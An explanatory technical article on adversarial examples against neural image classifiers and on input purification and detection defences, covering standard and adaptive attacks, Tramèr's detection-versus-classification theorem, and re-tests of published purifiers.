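# Defending neural networks against adversarial perturbations by purifying or detecting inputs

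## Adversarial perturbations and the two ways of screening inputs

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "truck" or "airplane". The best ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numerical settings in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. In 2013 two groups of researchers, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, showed that slight changes to a picture can make these networks return a wrong label. Someone who can edit the picture before the network receives it can usually find such a change, often one too faint for a person to see. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example.

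Adversarial perturbations can still fool a classifier when its input comes from a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and found that a large fraction of the photographs still fooled the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists well-known cases that include stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes.

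A defender can retrain the network to resist such changes, or leave it unchanged and screen its inputs by purification or detection. Purification processes every input to remove a possible perturbation before the classifier receives it. Detection computes a score for an input or a set of inputs and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Most research on both methods concerns images, so the examples here do too.

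### What counts as an adversarial example

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let $g$ be a classifier that assigns a score $g_k(x)$ to each possible label $k$ and returns the label with the highest score. Let $x$ be a picture that $g$ labels correctly as $c$. Then a picture $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

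$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

and $z$ is a valid image. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. To find such a $z$, the attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label, and solves

$$\max_{z} \; L(g(z), c) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|z - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

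The attacker wants a wrong label but increases the loss instead, because labels change in jumps and a smooth quantity is much easier to increase step by step.

The double bars with the subscript $p$ denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. Nearly all the work on purifiers and detectors uses the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

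An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by at most 8 levels each. An image file stores these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can go below zero.

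An $L_2$ budget, by contrast, applies to all the pixels together. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every number by a little over 2 levels, or a single number by 127. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels gives an $L_2$ size of about 1.74, so for changes spread over the whole picture, a budget of 0.5 is tighter than a limit of 8 levels per number.

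In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that changes of 8 levels out of 255 can be enough to fool a network because their effects add up. If a unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the increase is about 96 times the average weight, although each input has moved only slightly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since about half of it lowers the sum. A purifier therefore has to disrupt the alignment between the perturbation and the weights without spoiling the picture.

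Norms are only a rough proxy for whether a person would notice a change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats. It still recommends the setting as a useful exercise, because a system that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

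Most of the evidence comes from two datasets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images or a sample of them. The usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 ($L_\infty$) or 0.5 ($L_2$) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 ($L_\infty$) for ImageNet.

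### The standard attacks

A standard attack is a published attack that targets only the classifier and ignores any defence around it. Most standard attacks use the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the gradient with about as much computation as one training step.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

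$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(g(x), c)).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it clips any value that has moved outside the budget. For a budget of 8 levels, their rule gives ten steps of one level each.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM started from a random point inside the budget, often with several restarts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

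The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. In place of the worst picture within a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ falls to zero once the wrong label wins, and the constant $c$ (here a weight, not a label) balances the two terms. An extra setting makes the attacker hold out for a wrong label with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the attack against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded every time.

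*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) requires access to the classifier's scores, but not to its gradients or other internals. It repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of pixels by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, which searches for the nearest wrong label, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein built it because defence papers kept overstating their results, often because their attacks were badly tuned. They ran it on more than 50 published models. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

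An experiment by Croce and Hein shows how a standard attack can fail without the classifier being any safer. When a network is extremely confident, its loss is so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model with this property and divided its raw scores by a constant, which cannot change which label scores highest. This restored the gradients, and PGD then gave a much lower and more accurate figure for the model's robustness. Researchers call the general problem gradient masking. Croce and Hein include Square Attack in their set of attacks partly because masking does not affect it.

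Defences are still usually tested against these attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, mostly at a perturbation size of 8/255. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, describe it as a minimal test for a new defence, for reasons related to what the attacker knows.

### What the attacker knows

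The weakest attacker considered here sees only the classifier's outputs, either the scores for every label or just the winning label. This attacker can run Square Attack if the scores are available. The attacker can also train a substitute network and craft adversarial examples against it, since examples that fool one network often fool another.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute gradients and run all the attacks listed above. But a defended system also screens its inputs, and the attacker may not know this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three attackers by what they know about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has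 the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, lists the attacker's knowledge of the classifier and of the detector separately. It helps to make the same distinction when reading any defence paper. "White-box" means full knowledge, but an attack described this way may use full knowledge of the classifier and none of the purifier or detector in front of it. A good result against such an attack is much weaker evidence for the defence than the term suggests.

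An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole system. On paper the modification is small. Against a purifier $p$, the attacker maximises the loss after purification:

$$\max_z \; L(g(p(z)), c) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|z - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

Against a detector with score $s$ and threshold $t$, the attacker keeps the original problem and adds the condition $s(z) \leq t$, so the image must both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Either problem can be hard to solve well, especially when the purifier is random or slow.

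An attacker with full knowledge of the defence is the strictest test, because they can use every attack available to someone who knows less. A defence that withstands their best attack therefore withstands less informed attackers too, but one that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against them. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper is the standard illustration, since attacks built for the ten detectors they examined defeated all of them.

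Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the method and permits only secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

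Attackers must also stay within the limits the defender claims. If a defender claims robustness up to 8/255, an attack with larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

### One picture through a purifier and a detector

For example, an undefended classifier might correctly label a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck. After an attacker perturbs the photograph using PGD with a budget of 8/255, the classifier labels it "ship", although a person still sees a truck.

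A purifier changes the attacked picture, for example by blurring it or by adding noise and rebuilding it with a generative model, and passes only the new version to the classifier. If this removes enough of the perturbation, the classifier labels the picture "truck" again. If not, the system still returns a label, either "ship" or some third one, without any warning.

A detector leaves the attacked picture unchanged and computes a score from it, perhaps using the classifier's internal activity or how a little added noise affects the label. If the score is above the threshold, the system withholds the label and flags the input; otherwise it outputs the classifier's label, "ship". The operator decides what to do with flagged inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests passing them to a person or to another defence.

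Both kinds of screening can harm clean inputs, which are the majority in most deployments. The purifier processes the original, unattacked truck as if it had been perturbed. This removes some real detail, and occasionally the truck is then classified as an automobile. The detector leaves the picture intact but sometimes flags it, and then a legitimate user gets no answer. The rate of these false alarms depends on the threshold and can be high enough to make a detector unusable. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean pictures. Both kinds of screening also add computation to every input, from almost nothing for a simple filter to many extra network runs for a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into a picture in small steps.

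### Adversarial training, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The main alternative puts the cost into the classifier itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right label for the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

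The inner part is the attack from earlier in this section, with $y$ for the correct label. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even the worst perturbation does little harm on average. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps per batch to solve the inner part, which takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The method also requires control of the weights and the training data. A company that rents a classifier controls neither, but it can still put a purifier in front of the classifier or use a detector that needs only the input and the returned scores.

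Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. Its robust accuracy depended on who was attacking:

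| Attack on the adversarially trained network, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so a robust accuracy is nearly meaningless unless the attack is named. Any measured value is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it.

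Adversarial training has improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The models' clean accuracy was still lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. A purifier or detector has to compete with those figures, but it starts with an advantage because it can be paired with an ordinary classifier that has full clean accuracy.

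Both measures apply directly to a purifier, as long as the tester scores the label that the classifier gives the purified input. A detector needs an extra convention, because an attacked input that it flags has no label to score. The usual solution is to report system robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs that the system either flags or classifies correctly. A detector that flags everything scores 100% on this measure, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate.

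## Choosing whether to correct an input or reject it

With a purifier, the system always gives an answer, though sometimes a wrong one. A detector lets the system withhold its answer, which helps only if there is a fallback, such as passing the input to a person, using a second sensor or asking the user to try again. The choice between correcting and rejecting therefore depends on how harmful a missing answer is compared with a wrong one.

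Rejection suits a banking app that reads photographed cheques. Suppose a clerk costs the bank $2 per flagged cheque, a misread cheque costs $500 on average, and the classifier would still misread one flagged cheque in ten after purification. Correcting then costs $50 per flagged cheque on average, against $2 for rejecting. In general, rejecting a flagged input is cheaper when

$$F < qW,$$

where $F$ is the cost of the fallback, $W$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $q$ is the chance that the corrected answer is wrong.

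Correction suits a camera that keeps a car in its lane. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres a second, so nobody can inspect a flagged frame before the car has to steer. If the car has no other sensor, a best guess from a purified frame is probably better than nothing. If it has a second sensor that an attacker can't easily fool at the same time, $F$ drops and rejection looks better. Some systems purify only the inputs that a detector flags.

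Attackers can also exploit fallbacks. Asking for another photograph helps an honest user whose hand shook, but it also gives an attacker another attempt. If people review flagged inputs, an attacker can overwhelm them by sending many images that the detector flags.

### Whether detection is the easier task

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, against a worst-case attacker and ignoring computing time, the advantage of detection over correction is limited to a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Many researchers have considered detection easier because a detector only has to detect that something is wrong, while a purifier and classifier together have to recover the right label.

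The theorem uses a strict definition of success. Let $f_{\text{det}}$ be a classifier with a detector attached, which returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$ for "rejected". For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, it succeeds at budget $\epsilon$ if

$$f_{\text{det}}(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon,$$

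where $d$ is the distance between two pictures, for example in the $L_\infty$ norm. The share of pictures on which it succeeds is its robust accuracy with detection. This is a stricter relative of system robust accuracy, because the clean picture must also get its correct label. A detector that flags everything scores zero. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so it succeeds only if every picture within the budget gets the label $y$. For the theorem, a purifier followed by a classifier is just another classifier, so the result compares the two kinds of screening directly.

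The theorem says that anyone with a detector that reaches a given robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$ can build a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$. The classifier's clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's. It handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
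3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker finds an $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of a picture $x$ that makes the new classifier return a wrong label. There are three ways this could have happened, and in each of them the original detector also fails on $x$:

- The detector accepted $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label. Since $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, it is certainly within $\epsilon$, so the detector isn't robust on $x$.
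- The detector rejected $\hat{x}$, and the search found a picture $x'$ that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Both $x$ and $x'$ are within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two pictures is never longer than a detour through a third, so $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ away from $x$. The detector therefore accepts a wrongly labelled picture inside its own budget.
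- The search found nothing, and the random label was wrong. But $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so the detector must reject the clean picture $x$, which also counts as a failure.

The new classifier therefore fails on no more pictures than the detector does. Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and the input is a photograph of a truck. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels, and the search may change it by up to 4 more. Every picture the search can reach is then within 8 levels of the original, where the detector never accepts the label "ship".

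The argument comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can detect or correct errors. A simple code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Two flipped digits can't turn one valid word into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. If there is only one error, the receiver can correct it by choosing the nearest valid word, so 010 becomes 000. In Tramèr's version, clean pictures correspond to valid words and the perturbation corresponds to the errors.

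Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can turn a classifier with a given robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector whose robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$ is at least as high. The detector runs the classifier on the input, searches within $\epsilon/2$ for a picture with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. If this detector accepts an attacked picture $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label, then the classifier gives that wrong label to every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the one halfway between $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$. The halfway picture is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust on $x$.

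In the converse, however, the detector rejects any clean picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$, even if the classifier labels that picture correctly. Its clean accuracy therefore falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What a 90% claim implies, in 2022 and now

Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector that achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier can achieve 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr was writing, the best known figure at 4/255 was about 79%, from a classifier that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained in 2021 without external data. Most researchers would have been very sceptical of a new classifier that beat this by 11 points, and Tramèr argues that they should be equally sceptical of the detector.

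Classifiers have improved since then. The top model in the CIFAR-10 table of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The record seems to have lasted, since the 98 RobustBench models that Bunzel compared at this budget in 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024.

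Bunzel gave a higher figure for the most robust model, 75.28%. This matches the result that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues reported in *MeanSparse* (2024) after modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Their method takes values inside the network that are close to their average and replaces them with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. RobustBench now lists the modified network at 73.10%, slightly below the original. The drop from 75.28% is probably due to a stronger attack, since RobustBench is meant to record the best known estimate for each model, including results from adaptive attacks. Amini and colleagues also acknowledge that their method masks gradients. The safer figure for the current record is therefore 73.71%.

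Redoing the comparison requires the record model's accuracy at 4/255, which the RobustBench table doesn't give. It must lie between 73.71% and 93.68%, because a smaller budget can't help the attacker. Results for a smaller network, which Amini and colleagues tested at many budgets, allow a rough estimate. Without modification, that network's accuracy was 84.59% on clean pictures, 68.88% at 4/255 and 49.12% at 8/255, so about 44% of the total drop had occurred by 4/255. If the record model's accuracy falls in the same proportion, it is about 85% at 4/255. As a check, the same rule gives about 78% for the larger Rebuffi networks trained without external data, close to the 79% that Tramèr reports.

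So a claim of 90% at 8/255 would still imply a better classifier than any on RobustBench, but by about 5 points instead of 11. A claim of 85%, which would have implied a breakthrough in 2022, would now imply a classifier that roughly matches the record.

Measuring the accuracy at half the budget is better than estimating it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each picture. The results give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, from which a tester can read the value at $\epsilon/2$. The best model at one budget may not be the best at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_\infty$ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. But their attacks all rely on gradients, so the curves aren't trustworthy for a classifier that masks its gradients.

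There may also be a limit to how much robustness a defence can plausibly claim. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The formulas level off near 90% at 8/255, even with unlimited computation. To find out why, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They often mislabelled them too, and the team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If the three had labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%.

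This was a very small study, but combined with the theorem it gives a reason to doubt reports of detectors with much more than 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. Such a detector would imply a classifier at 8/255 that does better than those three people.

### The audit of 14 published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so in most cases he had to derive a lower bound from other figures:

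$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error}).$$

The miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector fails to flag, and the clean error is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The true figure may be higher than the bound because one input can count towards several of these errors. Both detection rates must come from the same threshold. An AUROC alone doesn't give those rates, so Tramèr left out detectors whose papers reported only an AUROC.

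For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a clean error of 5% at an $L_2$ budget of 4, so the bound is 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% at a budget of 2.

The audit also covered four detectors with $L_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10, by Ma and Liu (2019), Roth and colleagues (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018) and Li and colleagues (2019):

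| Detector | Budget | Robust accuracy with detection implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, and none of the papers mentioned this. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all. For one ImageNet detector, the margin was small, at 7% against 5%. The detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that didn't imply a classifier better than the best known. A claim like that isn't extraordinary, but it may still be wrong.

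Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Researchers have since broken a number of these detectors with stronger attacks. Testing with an adaptive attack isn't enough either if the attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they allowed an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, much more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the picture with a genuine example of another digit, which a detector should not flag. Even so, the paper's results implied a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%.

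Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given picture. For these defences, the published results agree closely with the theorem. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector reached 37%. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. This agreement gives some support for using the theorem as a rule of thumb, although Tramèr considers the theorem less meaningful for certified defences, because unlimited computation could plausibly produce much better certificates.

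### Limits of the theorem

The classifier in the proof is impractical. Whenever the detector rejects an input, the classifier has to search a huge set of images for one the detector accepts, and for a neural network no known method guarantees success in a reasonable time. So a breakthrough in detection wouldn't immediately lead to a usable robust classifier.

A surprising claim about a detector could still hold if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr leaves this question open but is sceptical, because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by a shortage of training data than by a shortage of computation. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but they struggle to do as well on new ones. The classifier in the proof needs no extra training data, since it uses the finished detector and adds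 computation only when it classifies an input.

The factor of two can still be useful in practice. If the record CIFAR-10 model has about 85% robust accuracy at 4/255, the converse turns it into a detector that handles about 85% of pictures safely at 8/255. The same model gets only 73.71% right at that budget when it must always answer. However, the detector would also reject about 9% of clean pictures that the model labels correctly. When attacks are rare, nearly all of those rejections affect honest users, so the gain is worthwhile only if the fallback is easy to provide or a successful attack would be very harmful.

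The theorem also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the usual norms do. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, which are small altered regions that an attacker places in a picture, because the usual measure for patches doesn't obey the inequality.

Finally, the theorem concerns the worst picture within the budget, which an attacker who ignores the detector won't necessarily find. A detector might flag 95% of the pictures that PGD produces and still accept some other adversarial example near almost every clean picture. Such a detector would have very low robust accuracy with detection, but it would still stop most attackers who run PGD against the classifier alone.

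## Purifying with filters and early generative models

The first purifiers were ordinary image filters, which need little computation and work in front of any classifier. Researchers then turned to generative models, which learn what clean images look like. Both approaches did well against standard attacks, but most of these defenses failed once attackers took the purifier into account.

### Four filters

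Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested the best-known filters on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Their ResNet-50 classifier labels 76% of clean pictures correctly.

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. This tends to remove faint, fine-grained perturbations, but it also removes some real texture. The loss of clean accuracy depends on the quality setting. Guo and colleagues used 75 out of 100. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) warns that adjusting the compression rate alone guarantees neither clean nor robust accuracy.

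Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel has blue 3, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can't change the rounded value, since everything from 0 to 11 becomes 0. But red 200 becomes 182 and red 208 becomes 219, so the filter turns a change of 8 into one of 37. If the colour values are evenly spread, adding 8 pushes about 22% of them across a rounding boundary, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer values but leaves the average change at 8. The filter also removes gentle shading. A detection method called feature squeezing combines a reduced colour range with a smoothing filter. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) also tested this kind of combination and reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 84%.

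Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the picture $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $x$ is the input, $M$ is 1 for the values it kept and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so the result is smooth wherever the kept pixels allow it. This removes small speckles, along with some genuine texture. It is also slow for a filter, because every input needs its own optimisation.

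Image quilting replaces every 5-by-5 patch of an image with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs, then stitches the replacements together. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, although the attacker still influences which patches the filter picks. The result is visibly patchy, and an ordinary classifier is much less accurate on clean images after quilting.

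Guo and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on filtered images, which gives up purification's advantage of working without retraining. Clean accuracy was then 66.29% with total variation minimisation, a loss of roughly 10 points, and 69.66% with quilting, a loss of roughly 6 points.

Quilting worked less well when the attacker had the retrained network instead of the original one. With perturbations of about 6% of the picture's $L_2$ size, the retrained classifier with quilting was 64% to 66% accurate on pictures made to fool the original network, but only 31% to 40% accurate on pictures made to fool the retrained network itself. Neither attack took the filter into account. JPEG and colour reduction were weak defences in the second test. Guo and colleagues concluded that a good filter should be random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker can't compute a gradient through it.

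### Purifiers that learn from clean pictures

Learned purifiers are based on the hypothesis that natural pictures occupy a small region of the space of all possible pictures, and that adversarial examples lie just outside it. If so, a model of that region can move an attacked picture back into it.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) detects and purifies adversarial inputs with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder only on clean pictures, adding a little random noise for CIFAR-10. The system flags an input if it differs too much from the autoencoder's output, or if the classifier's scores for the two differ too much. Otherwise it passes the autoencoder's output to the classifier. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Under a Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack on the classifier alone, the system flagged or correctly classified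 93.7% of the attacked pictures, while the undefended classifier classified none correctly.

PixelDefend uses a generative model called PixelCNN, which predicts each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole picture:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Finding the most probable picture within a set distance of the input would be ideal but is too hard, so PixelDefend goes through the picture row by row and sets each value to the most probable one within 16 levels of the original, given the values it has already set. The distance has to exceed the largest change the attacker is likely to make, but if it is too large, the purifier starts to erase the picture's subject. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered an ordinary ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and raised its accuracy under the strongest of several standard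 attacks at 8/255 from 0% to 46%. It processed only 3.6 CIFAR-10 pictures per second on a 2017 graphics card.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. Given an input $x$, the purifier looks for the nearest picture that the generator can produce:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

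1. Choose ten random starting points for $z$.
2. From each, take 200 gradient steps that bring $G(z)$ closer to $x$.
3. Give the classifier the closest picture found, and discard the input.

The number of steps needs tuning. In one test on handwritten digits from MNIST, accuracy under an FGSM attack rose from 80% with 25 steps to 93% with 400, then fell to 91% with 1,600, because a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation. Accuracy on clean pictures kept rising, so tuning on clean pictures alone would lead to too many steps. The number of starting points mattered even more. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack was 53% with one starting point and 90% with ten. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and 200 steps take about 0.7 seconds per picture.

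### Hidden gradients and the re-tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them appeared robust because their design hid the gradient, a built-in form of the gradient masking described earlier.

A purifier can hide gradients in several ways. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A random filter gives a different gradient each time. A purifier that runs a long loop, such as PixelDefend or Defense-GAN, behaves like an extremely deep network, so gradients can vanish or explode during backpropagation. Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend by backpropagating through it. After about ten hours on 100 images, the attack returned the originals unchanged. They took this as evidence that the defence was hard to break.

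Athalye and colleagues got round the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier $p$ and classifier $g$ forwards, so the loss is correct. When working backwards to get the gradient, the attacker replaces the purifier with a smooth stand-in. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged:

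$$\nabla_x L(g(p(x)), c) \approx \nabla_u L(g(u), c) \Big|_{u = p(x)}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified picture and uses it to change the unpurified one. For colour reduction, this means assuming that raising a pixel's red value by one level before the filter raises it by one level after. This is wrong for nearly every pixel but about right on average, and the errors largely cancel over many steps. If the purifier is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

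| Purifier | Dataset and perturbation | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest filter from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, 1% of the picture's $L_2$ size | over 60% | 0% |
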